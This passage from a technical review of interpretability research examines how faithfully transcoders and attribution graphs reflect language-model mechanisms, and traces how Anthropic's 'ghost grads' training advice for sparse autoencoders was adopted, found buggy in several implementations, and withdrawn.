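The uncorrected replacement model has no such guarantee, so its 50% match with the original's next token is more informative. The researchers drew the test prompts at random from the Pile, an open collection of text, excluding its books. They kept only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This makes the test harder than ordinary text, because if the original gives its first choice 40% and its second 35%, a small error can swap them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile without mentioning the filter, so a reader could mistake it for the rate on ordinary text. The figure applies only to the research model, and Haiku's transcoder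 had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

Other researchers have reported much closer matches on narrower material. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens in the study's tasks. The researchers concluded that a poor transcoder could not explain why they had failed to find a particular circuit in a model of that size. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator without error correction, and the generator produced qualitatively the same pictures on 512 prompts. The researchers considered this faithful enough for circuit analysis. Both conclusions go further than the evidence, because a replacement model can produce the same token or picture through different steps.

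Replacing many layers at once is also harder than replacing a few. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image-recognition model performed about as well as normal when transcoders replaced its late layers, but worse when they replaced every layer at every token position.

### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues ran three tests of whether the research model responds to changes as its graphs predict. In the first, they switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's influence in the graph, counted along all paths, predicted the change better than its direct edges to the output, and both were better predictors than the feature's strength alone.

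In the second test, the researchers again switched off each feature, but now recorded the effect on the features downstream of it. Across 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 when two lists have the same order. The result is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the features that matter most to one another, but it doesn't show that the sizes of the effects in the graphs are accurate. Because influence has no sign, the researchers ignored whether each effect was an increase or a decrease.

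The third test was the most demanding because it compared the whole internal state of the original model with that of the local replacement model. The researchers changed the residual stream at one token position in both models and measured how activations in later layers shifted. They tried random directions, the directions that features read, and changes to an upstream feature, the last of which they considered the most realistic. They held attention fixed in both models, so the test leaves out any disagreement that comes from attention.

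One layer after the change, the replacement model's predicted shift and the true shift had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With that similarity, even a predicted shift of the best possible length would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. So at this distance the replacement model gets the size of the response roughly right, and most of the error is in the direction of the response.

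As the discrepancies compound over further layers, the direction of the response gets gradually worse and its size can become badly wrong. The researchers suspect the errors in size occur because the local replacement model holds the rescaling of the residual stream constant. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but they were slightly less faithful in direction and clearly less faithful in size, so a team that judged its transcoders only by reconstruction error would miss this problem.

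The researchers concluded that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level". These tests reasonably support a graph's link between two features in neighbouring layers, but they give much less support to a chain across most of the model.

### Interventions that confirm a graph too easily

These results seem to conflict with the case studies, where interventions usually had the effects the researchers expected. One reason is that some of those interventions were almost certain to succeed.

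With attention fixed, direct edges are linear, so if a researcher lowers the first of two connected features, the second has to fall by almost exactly the amount the edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues write that steering experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such edges, and that the result is guaranteed if the intervention ends at the layer where the second feature reads its input. These experiments therefore test the graph only through their later effects. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", for example, suppressing the features for "Digital" lowers the features for saying a word with D in the right place. The features for saying "DA" fall as well, which is informative because it depends on how the model responds to the first change.

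The choice of layers weakens the check further. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers have to choose which layers to change it in. They fix the MLP outputs inside the chosen range in advance to avoid counting the same effect twice. They typically tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. If each of ten ranges had an independent 10% chance of producing a misleading effect, at least one would do so 65% of the time. Neighbouring ranges aren't independent, so the real problem is smaller. But if a graph is right about the mechanism, researchers should be able to use it to predict which layers matter before they test them.

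The researchers also had to choose how strong to make each intervention. Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so they set features to negative multiples of their original strength. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature for saying a word with A as its second letter had only a minor effect, but reversing it at five times that strength had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. But a very strong intervention may also put the model in a state that no text would produce.

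Some results were specific enough to be at least partly convincing. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit of the correct sum, 95, and added 9 to itself for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

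This sensitivity to method extends beyond transcoders. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for earlier kinds of circuit depend heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers switch off parts of a model.

### Steps that cross-layer features hide

When the cross-layer transcoder shortened the chain of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it left out a feedback loop as well as repetition. In the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The loop is missing from the cross-layer graph because the Copenhagen features there exert all their effects from the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues call this an example of unfaithfulness to the extent that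 the loop also exists in the original model. It may not, since the evidence for it comes from another set of transcoders.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented in 2026, uses a small network whose steps the researchers had set by hand, so its true mechanism was known. The network takes two pairs of true-or-false inputs and decides whether exactly one input in each pair is true. Its first layer examines each pair and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible input combinations, but it used no features in the second layer. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone reading the resulting graph would conclude that the network looks up the answer in one step, when it actually computes it in two.

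The sparsity penalty encourages a transcoder to skip intermediate steps. It depends on the length of a feature's output weights across all layers, taken as one vector, so a feature that writes to four layers with weights of length 1 in each has a total length of 2. Four separate features that each write to one layer with weights of length 1 would have a total of 4. Writing to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there.

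The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained together had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also compared graphs of how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The graph from the separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The two graphs support different theories of memorisation, but nobody knows the true circuit, so the graph from the separate transcoders could be the wrong one.

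Anthropic's perturbation tests did not reveal this difference. The two kinds of transcoder were about equally faithful in direction. Separate transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but their error then grew slightly faster. An average over many perturbations can be the same for both even if one regularly leaves out intermediate steps.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's note of 7 August 2025 demonstrates a different failure in an even simpler setting. He writes that he had underestimated how much changed when the team moved from autoencoders to transcoders. A transcoder can give a false account of a layer's computation even if every feature is readable and the error is small, whereas a poor set of autoencoder features may be unhelpful but is not misleading.

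His toy layer replaces each number in its input by its absolute value. Two ReLU neurons per number are enough:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zero, easily finds this solution. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on *p* and outputs *p*, and its ordinary features for the first three numbers stopped firing on *p*. The transcoder had memorised *p*, although the layer itself treats *p* like any other input.

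The sparsity penalty is again the cause, because the memorising feature handles *p* with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that the effect depends on the product of how often the input repeats and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

A slight change to the input reveals the mistake. Suppose the memorising feature has a strength of ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes that strength to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it gives the correct answer. On (0.9, 1, 1) the true answer is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it makes each output depend on all three inputs.

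A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes with each input. Olah proposed adding the squared difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's to the training loss. Calculating this difference in full would take a great deal of computation, but comparing how the layer and transcoder respond to random directions gives the same result on average and takes little. In the toy model, the added term removed the memorising feature and left only slight distortions in the ordinary ones.

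Olah also describes two obstacles to using Jacobian matching on real models. First, a transcoder can artificially improve the match with features that have large weights but are barely active, and so add little to the sparsity penalty. Second, superposition makes a perfect match undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains one large component for the concept and nine small ones that are side effects. A good transcoder should leave out the small ones. Nobody knows exactly how close the match should be. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes Jacobian matching as forcing a transcoder to learn a more similar procedure, which is a stronger claim than Olah makes.

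The toy model shows that unfaithful features can arise, but not how common they are. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so the conditions for such features exist. But language models also memorise passages, so a feature that fires on one passage could reflect the model's own mechanism or be an artifact of the transcoder. Olah notes that having to match the true activations after every layer limits how unfaithful a transcoder can be. Even so, he writes that faithfulness was the team's greatest concern about these methods at the time, ahead of whether their descriptions are as simple as possible.

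### Replacing features with transforms

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, another informal note from that summer, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose changing the transcoder itself. They argue that transcoders "shatter" computation into too many small pieces. For addition, Haiku's transcoder had separate features for facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so one simple operation could cover many such facts.

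A transcoder feature can only add more or less of one fixed direction. The proposed replacement, called a MOLT, uses transforms that act on the whole input:

output = sum over transforms of *g*(*e* · *x* − *b*) × *UVx*

Here *e* and *b* determine when a transform is active, *g* sets its strength, and the matrices *U* and *V* determine what it does to the input *x*. Only a few transforms are active at a time. Each has a limited rank, which is the number of independent directions it can handle. In the best runs, the ranks ranged from 32 to 512.

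On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs balanced error and sparsity better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. On the 18-layer research model, with equally many active units, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially more similar to the true ones than the transcoders' were, and they stayed that way as the MOLTs grew. The transcoders' Jacobians appeared to become less similar with size, which agrees with the perturbation tests from March. The difference in rank helps explain this. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while a single transform can respond to several hundred.

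Unlike the other two notes from July and August, this one reports results on real models. But the researchers tested only one layer at a time and had not yet compared Jacobians on Haiku. They also found it harder to interpret what a transform does than when it is active. One transform is clearly active on Spanish text, for example, and another on full stops. In the graphs, however, a "France" feature might activate a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to the explanation. MOLTs are therefore more faithful but somewhat harder to read, and the researchers did not claim that they were strictly better.

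An outside group developed a closely related design, a mixture of decoders, at about the same time. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) reports that this design balances sparsity and accuracy significantly better than transcoders do and remains competitive on interpretability. This supports the idea that transforms suit MLP layers better than single directions do, but it supports the claim about faithfulness less strongly, because accuracy again measures outputs rather than mechanism.

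### Comparing transcoders with known parts

Researchers can test a transcoder more directly if they know what it should find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. The model's neurons were far easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model of the same quality, and each MLP layer's output is by construction a sum of eight known vectors.

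They then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of features and the correct number of active ones. For each neuron, they looked for the learned feature whose output direction was most similar:

| | Normalised reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity with the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |

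Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how much better the transcoder did, and their result supports Anthropic's decision to use transcoders for circuits. But although the transcoder reproduced 99% of the layer's output, many of its features pointed well away from the true ones. This is consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' warning that even a perfect reconstruction would not guarantee the right mechanism. The model is tiny, but the task should be harder in a real one, because researchers would not know the right dictionary size.

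*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the test to ordinary language models. One of its two lead researchers works at Anthropic and the other was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the paper isn't fully independent of the company. It examines 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and finds that many features closely copy a single neuron of the original model. In late layers, such features typically account for about half of all activity.

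The features that copy neurons also account for nearly all of the transcoder's faithfulness. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the true one. The similarity was the same with only the features that copy neurons, and about 0.05 with only the remaining features. The remaining features also changed more between training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starts, only about 22,000 features appeared in both, close to the 20,480 expected if each neuron counted once for positive values and once for negative values.

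The figure of 0.3 doesn't contradict Anthropic's 0.8, because the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's main test measured the response to a change in one upstream feature, whereas a Jacobian covers changes in every direction, including many that may never occur in text. Olah's argument about superposition also implies that even an ideal transcoder would score below 1. The finding that almost all of the agreement comes from copied neurons is harder to dismiss, because the other features should have added something to the match if they were real combinations of neurons.

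Some features clearly represent the model's own mechanism. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The transcoders contained copies of these neurons, and removing the copies' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The researchers made only a preliminary check of two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as a sign that the connections across layers are not faithful. This is consistent with the result from the small network, where a cross-layer transcoder skipped a step. But a feature that truly combines work from several layers might also resemble no single neuron, so the correlation alone can't establish that the connections are unfaithful.

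### Interference weights and global circuits

An attribution graph describes only one prompt, even if it is perfectly faithful. The team's larger aim is a global circuit, a description of how features interact on every input. Transcoders seem to offer one, because the direct connection between two features is a fixed number called a virtual weight. It measures how much the direction one feature writes overlaps with the direction the other reads.

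Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them overlap a little. In the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions, a layer that just copies each concept should have a weight of 1 from each concept to itself and 0 to the others, but the weights to the others are −0.5. These weights exist only because the concepts have to share space, and the team calls them interference weights.

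Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for naming a game led to apparently unrelated features. Even among the very largest positive weights in a sample, a significant share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features occur together:

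adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (*s* × *t*) ÷ average of *t*

Here *s* and *t* are the strengths of the first and second features. With this adjustment, more of the top connections made sense. But a feature that always switches another one off is never active alongside it, so the formula gives their connection a weight of zero. The adjustment also ranks some extremely small virtual weights near the top, so it does much more than remove noise. The researchers had the most success when they considered only features active on addition problems, where most of the global connections were easy to interpret.

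*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 29 July 2025) reproduces the problem in small networks where the researchers know which weights ought to exist. The first network has 100 features sharing 20 dimensions. When the researchers trained it twice from different random starts, the real weights agreed between the two runs but the interference weights did not. Most interference weights in this network are also smaller than the real ones, so one could ignore small weights. The second network has 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task. Its real and interference weights overlap in size, and no simple cut-off separates them.

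The note discusses defining interference either as the difference between a weight and the value it would have without superposition, or as a weight whose removal doesn't make the model's predictions worse. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to a large model, since a transcoder with 10 million features has about 100 trillion pairs of features to check. Measures that need less computation, such as the adjusted weight above, looked promising in the toy networks as ways to keep the weights that matter most for the loss.

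Olah and colleagues thought safety research could probably ignore interference weights, because they do not help the model, but they were not fully convinced. The weights still affect the model's behaviour, and some researchers suspect they are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. The note suggests that global analysis may be possible only if researchers can safely ignore these weights.

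In 2025 the evidence that real models have interference weights was indirect. Plots from the toy networks resembled plots from the 2023 work on a one-layer language model. A year later, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provided a direct example. In the small model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect.

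The researchers then tried to remove such weights from the whole model. Its 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million when written out as virtual weights. The researchers ranked these by how much each one changes the model's output. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But that still leaves tens of millions of weights for a model with one layer. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped the model's predictions on average, so a better ranking probably wouldn't make the description much smaller. The researchers suspect they need a different set of basic units, and they write that their measures don't scale well to frontier models.

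An outside researcher tried to prevent the problem during training. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, each feature can connect to only a few earlier ones, so the global circuit is sparse from the start. The features and connections were often interpretable. But in some cases feature splitting kept the method from finding the direction the model computes with, so a sparse circuit can still contain the wrong features.

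## Training advice that the monthly updates withdrew

In early 2024 the Circuits Updates gave practical advice on keeping a dictionary's features active long enough to be trained. Outside researchers began copying the advice within weeks, but Anthropic withdrew some of it two months after publishing it.

The L1 penalty lowers a feature's strength whenever the feature fires. If the feature's weighted sum falls below zero on every input, the ReLU always outputs zero, and small changes to the feature's weights no longer affect the loss. Training then stops updating those weights, so the feature stays dead but still uses computing power.

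Bricken and colleagues had resampled dead features at intervals during training, giving each one new weights aimed at activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a simple version in which the program picks a random activation for each dead feature, scales that activation's reconstruction error to length 1, and uses the result as the feature's new output direction. It sets the feature's encoder weights to a tenth of the same vector.

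### How ghost grads revive a feature

In January 2024, Anthropic's Jermyn and Templeton introduced ghost grads, which they described as working "significantly better" than resampling. The method adds a term to the loss so that dead features receive gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. For each batch of activations, the program takes these steps:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and calculate the error vector, *x* − *x̂*.
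2. Run it again with only the dead features, meaning those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, and replace the ReLU with the exponential function.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the error vector.
4. Calculate the squared distance between the scaled output and the error vector.
5. Multiply that distance by whatever factor makes it as large as the ordinary reconstruction error.
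6. Add the result to the loss.

Training treats the scaling factors in steps 3 and 5 as constants.

Suppose the error vector is (0, 2) and the only dead feature has the output direction (0.6, 0.8) and a weighted sum of −3. A ReLU turns −3 into 0, and its slope there is also 0. The exponential function gives a value and slope of about 0.05, so changing the weights has an effect. Scaled to length 1, the feature's output is (0.6, 0.8), and its squared distance from the error is 1.8. Training can reduce that distance by turning the output towards (0, 1) or lengthening it. Because the scaling factor is a constant, lengthening the output means raising the weighted sum from −3 towards zero, where the feature would start to fire again.

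With a single dead feature, the method turns the feature's direction towards the error. It raises the weighted sum if the direction is within 60 degrees of the error and lowers it otherwise. A revived feature should therefore help with something the autoencoder was missing.

Jermyn and Templeton reported that very few features died with ghost grads, and often none. Autoencoders trained this way did as well as those trained with resampling, or better, when both had the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute required, but Jermyn and Templeton argued that this was often worthwhile. In very large autoencoders, more than half the features could die even with resampling, so an autoencoder half the size with no dead features would have just as many live ones for the same compute.

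### From recommendation to withdrawal

The first doubts about ghost grads came a month later, in the February 2024 update. Conerly reported that a bug in Anthropic's code had marked every feature as dead for an initial stretch of training, so ghost grads acted on all of them. When the team fixed the bug, the training loss got worse.

Conerly also expressed less confidence in ghost grads than the team had before. They had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and he wrote that the team did not understand well why or when they helped. This considerably weakened the January argument, which was that the extra compute was worthwhile for very large autoencoders, because researchers need autoencoders of that size mainly for large models.

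In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that after other changes to their training, including bug fixes, ghost grads no longer brought a meaningful improvement. They withdrew the advice but did not retract the January results, and they still considered their earlier recommendations to have been "improvements to the training process we used at the time". They did not describe the new changes in detail because they wanted to vet them further first.

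In the April update, Anthropic replaced the earlier advice with a recipe that used neither resampling nor ghost grads, because less than 1% of features were dead at the end of training and neither method had lowered the loss. The team believed the most important change was to stop forcing every feature's output direction to have length 1 and instead multiply each feature's strength by that length in the sparsity penalty. The recipe also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which gives features time to become useful before the full penalty applies. The team had not tested each change separately, so the update doesn't establish which one kept the features alive.

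A month after the April tests, the results for Claude 3 Sonnet showed that the low rate of dead features did not hold for much larger dictionaries. Jermyn and Templeton had recommended ghost grads for just this situation, and the April tests don't settle whether the method would have helped there.

By January 2025, Anthropic had added a different term to the loss that applies a small penalty to any feature that isn't firing. The researchers called it extremely helpful in reducing dead features. It doesn't need a second run through the autoencoder or use the reconstruction error. They also chose starting offsets so that roughly 10,000 features would fire on each activation at first, which they thought was important for avoiding dead features.

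Anthropic added the same note above the January description of ghost grads and Conerly's February report, and added a similar one to the February advice on Beta1 and pruning. In all three places it left the original text in place, which is a good way to correct a page because readers can see both the old advice and the change. But the notes refer to the March update, which only explains that the benefit had disappeared. Readers have to find the April update themselves to learn what to do instead.

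### The ultralow density cluster

The February update also offered an explanation for a puzzle that Neel Nanda raised when he repeated the *Towards Monosemanticity* work. Bricken and colleagues had found that most features in very wide dictionaries fell into what they called the ultralow density cluster. These features fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning.

Nearly all the features in Nanda's cluster shared one encoder direction. Anthropic's researchers report that he found the same direction in runs with different random starts, while the features' output directions looked random. A direction that recurs across runs could be something the language model represents, but Nanda could not connect it to particular examples, sparsity or the model's vocabulary.

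Templeton, Batson and Henighan traced the direction to a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Almost every feature puts similar weights on these neurons, but ordinary features also put large weights on other neurons, while the features in the cluster put almost no weight on any others.

The researchers suggested that these features had never learned a useful output direction. Whenever one of them fired, training reduced its strength, and its weights on most neurons shrank towards zero. The weights on the weakly active neurons survived because the 2023 autoencoder subtracts an offset from the activations before encoding them, so each of these neurons gives the encoder nearly the same nonzero number on every token. If ten of them each give 0.2 and a feature has a weight of −0.5 on each, the feature's weighted sum falls by 1 on every token. Training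 can therefore use these weights to switch a feature off, just as it can by lowering the feature's own offset.

If this explanation is right, the shared direction is a by-product of training, and the cluster is another case of the L1 penalty killing features too early. The team called the explanation potential but confirmed some of its implications on larger models. The team's April recipe no longer subtracts the offset before encoding.

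### The tanh penalty and a misprinted formula

The February update also contains a negative result that the team later partly reversed. The researchers suspected that shrinkage from the L1 penalty was lowering their loss recovered, so they tried replacing the penalty on a feature of strength *f* with

penalty = (*A*/*B*) × tanh(*Bf*)

where *A* and *B* are numbers that the researchers choose. For a weak feature, this is almost the same as an L1 penalty of *Af*. But with *A* and *B* both 1, raising a feature's strength from 5 to 6 adds less than 0.0001 to the tanh penalty, compared with 1 for L1.

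The tanh penalty did better on the usual measures, often by a wide margin. Autoencoders trained with it recovered more of the loss for a given number of active features. But the features were much harder to interpret, which the researchers traced to features that fired too often, the most frequent on more than 10% of inputs. They varied both of the penalty's parameters and made small changes to the autoencoder, but the problem remained. They also considered whether the penalty was too weak overall. If so, strengthening it should have removed the frequent features, but it did not.

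The result is clear evidence that better scores on sparsity and loss recovered don't guarantee more readable features. The team stopped pursuing the approach because it no longer seemed promising. Eleven months later, the January 2025 recipe used tanh again, combined with JumpReLU. That update doesn't explain what happened to the features that activated too often, and the February page has no note about the change.

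The January 2025 page includes a more precise correction. An earlier version gave the range for the initial random weights as ±1/*n* instead of ±1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of 4,096 numbers, the misprint makes those weights 64 times too small. Anthropic gives both formulas at the top of the note, so anyone who copied the wrong one can see what to change.

Few people may have copied the recipe. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that most outside researchers ignored it because it came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. When the post's author tried the recipe, it solved the problems he had met with an earlier JumpReLU method, which needed about 2 billion tokens of training. It also worked on small artificial models, where he had never got the earlier method to work.

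### Faulty copies of ghost grads

Ghost grads had spread much faster. The open-source library dictionary_learning first used resampling, based on what *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* calls Anthropic's "wacky scheme". Its maintainers later added support for ghost grads, using code from an outside contributor.

Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, adopted ghost grads about a week after he learned of the January update. He used his version to train 12 autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, each with about 25,000 features. Training had previously taken him 20 hours for 50,000 features on a billion tokens. It now took 3 hours for 25,000 features on 300 million tokens. He gave ghost grads much of the credit, partly because he no longer had to resample. Each round of resampling had made the loss jump, and he had to wait for it to settle.

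The day after publishing the autoencoders, Bloom added a note that his code mistakenly applied a ReLU before the exponential function. A dead feature's weighted sum is negative, so the ReLU turned it into 0 and the exponential turned that into 1. Because the result was 1 whatever the sum had been, the slope was still zero, and the feature's encoder weights received no signal that could revive it.

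Bloom then ran further tests and reported that the autoencoders were still quite good. The later layers had few dead features because he had also made the dictionaries smaller. A correct version of ghost grads did reduce dead features, but the speed and quality of his first results were not evidence for the method.

His code later became SAELens, a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders. Its change log lists an early version of ghost grads marked "not working yet" and at least two fixes made after the method was running. A copy of the older code, *mats sae training*, turns ghost grads on in its example settings.

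*A note on ghost grads* describes a different mistake in several implementations by other programmers, which included the decoder's offset *b* in the dead features' output. The ordinary reconstruction already contains that offset, so the dead features should match the remaining error without it. Such mistakes are hard to notice because an autoencoder with a faulty ghost grads term may still train well, and Anthropic's own bug even improved the training loss.

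### Google DeepMind's tests

Google DeepMind gave the method its most thorough outside test. On 19 April 2024, Nanda, of its interpretability team, published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. The team modelled the post on Anthropic's updates and, in its summary, repeated Anthropic's request that readers treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Rajamanoharan compared ghost grads with resampling on models ranging from a one-layer model to one with 2.8 billion parameters. Ghost grads kept features alive and did better than training with no remedy. But for a given number of active features, they typically recovered less of the loss than resampling did.

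Rajamanoharan found a likely reason in the formula. Step 3 fixes the length of the dead features' combined output, so the method pushes each dead feature harder when there are fewer of them. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, a single dead feature receives the entire push, while 1,000 dead features receive about a thousandth of it each. He multiplied the ghost term by the share of features that are dead, which is 1/10,000 in the first case and 1/10 in the second. This gives each dead feature about the same push in both cases.

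With this change, ghost grads did about as well as resampling. Rajamanoharan conjectured that Anthropic's bug had helped because marking every feature as dead at the start spread the push over the whole dictionary, so no single feature received too much. His tests support this well. The original method improved the longer he treated all features as dead, up to 100,000 steps, but the corrected method hardly changed.

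Training also diverged occasionally, because a feature marked as dead sometimes fired strongly and the exponential function made its value enormous. Rajamanoharan fixed this by capping the function at 1. The table shows the effect of each version on a feature that is truly dead, with a weighted sum of −3, and on one that fires unexpectedly, with a weighted sum of 8:

| Function | Value at −3 | Slope at −3 | Value at 8 |
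|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Anthropic's exponential | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,981 |
| Bloom's first version | 1 | 0 | 2,981 |
| Google DeepMind's capped exponential | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default and never adopted ghost grads, because its own tests gave it no compelling reason to switch. It did not base the decision on Anthropic's withdrawal of the advice.

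*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites Anthropic's newest update at the time when it discusses Beta1, a setting of the standard training algorithm Adam. Adam changes each weight according to a running average of recent gradients, and Beta1 determines how much of the old average carries over to the next step. At 0.9, about 35% of a gradient's contribution remains after ten steps, so Adam can keep pushing a feature down after it has stopped firing. At 0, nothing carries over and the push ends at once. The paper reports that setting Beta1 to 0 had reduced the number of dead features in larger autoencoders, but that Anthropic's April recipe used 0.9.

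Google DeepMind adopted only one piece of the February advice, a Beta1 of 0, which Anthropic had already withdrawn. Google DeepMind made 0 its default because it sometimes helped and never hurt, while noting that Anthropic no longer saw any difference. The two results are compatible because the teams trained their autoencoders differently and the benefit of Beta1 depended on the other settings. Google DeepMind also tried two other ideas from the February list, allowing output directions shorter than 1 and removing the offset before encoding, but adopted neither.

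### How other researchers moved on

Some researchers learned of the withdrawal quickly. The primer, published in May 2024, calls ghost grads suboptimal and cites both Google DeepMind's tests and Anthropic's April update.

Software changed more slowly. SAELens added a replication of Anthropic's April recipe but kept ghost grads as an option. Its developers removed ghost grads in version 6, which was released on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens*, a list of the library's releases. That was about 16 months after Anthropic's March update. In their guide to the new version, the developers say they removed rarely used and outdated options because so many choices confused new users. They do not cite a test of ghost grads or Anthropic's withdrawal, but they credit the April update for how the library now sets its starting weights.

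The dictionary_learning library moved towards newer autoencoder designs. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* lists eight tested kinds and recommends BatchTopK as a good default. BatchTopK sets the average number of active features directly.

*SAELens*, Orchestra Research's guide for AI agents that train autoencoders, recommended turning on ghost grads when too many features are dead, even though it required version 6 or later of the library, which no longer has that option. In a later edition, Orchestra Research recommended raising the L1 penalty gradually instead.

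The idea behind ghost grads outlasted the original formula. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, introduced a similar loss term, AuxK. It typically trains the 512 dead features with the highest values to rebuild the error vector, and adds about 1/32 of their squared error to the loss. AuxK omits the scaling in steps 3 and 5 and increases compute by only about 10%, whereas Anthropic had estimated that ghost grads would double it.

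Researchers sometimes use the name "ghost gradients" for OpenAI's newer method. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025), for example, says it uses ghost gradients but credits the OpenAI work. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) cites Anthropic for the idea, uses a modified version that acts on selected dead features, and reports better results with it than without it. This result agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that ghost gradients are better than nothing, but it doesn't show that they are better than resampling.

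AuxK-style terms are still in use and can work well. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), one reduced the average number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216, although the result varied widely over three runs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at the recorded points in training. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of features are dead in standard ReLU autoencoders, even with dictionaries of only 4,000 features, and still lists ghost gradients among the standard remedies.

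*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a reason why ghost grads help in some cases and not in others. Some features are dead from the start because of where the model's activations lie, and others die during training. Ghost grads partly helped with deaths during training on some models, but they did not revive features that were dead from the start. Subtracting the average activation fixed those features but did not help with deaths during training. The exponential function in ghost grads may be part of the reason, because it gives the weakest push to the features furthest from firing. A feature with a weighted sum of −10 receives about a thousandth of the push that one at −3 receives.

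## Later notes that revised claims about how models represent concepts

In other notes, the team changed its view of how models represent concepts, which it had not done when it withdrew its advice on ghost grads. The largest reversal concerns the team's early plan to avoid superposition by training models without it.

### Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that a model's MLP layers apply to their neurons. The new function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share between 0 and 1 that is largest for the largest values:

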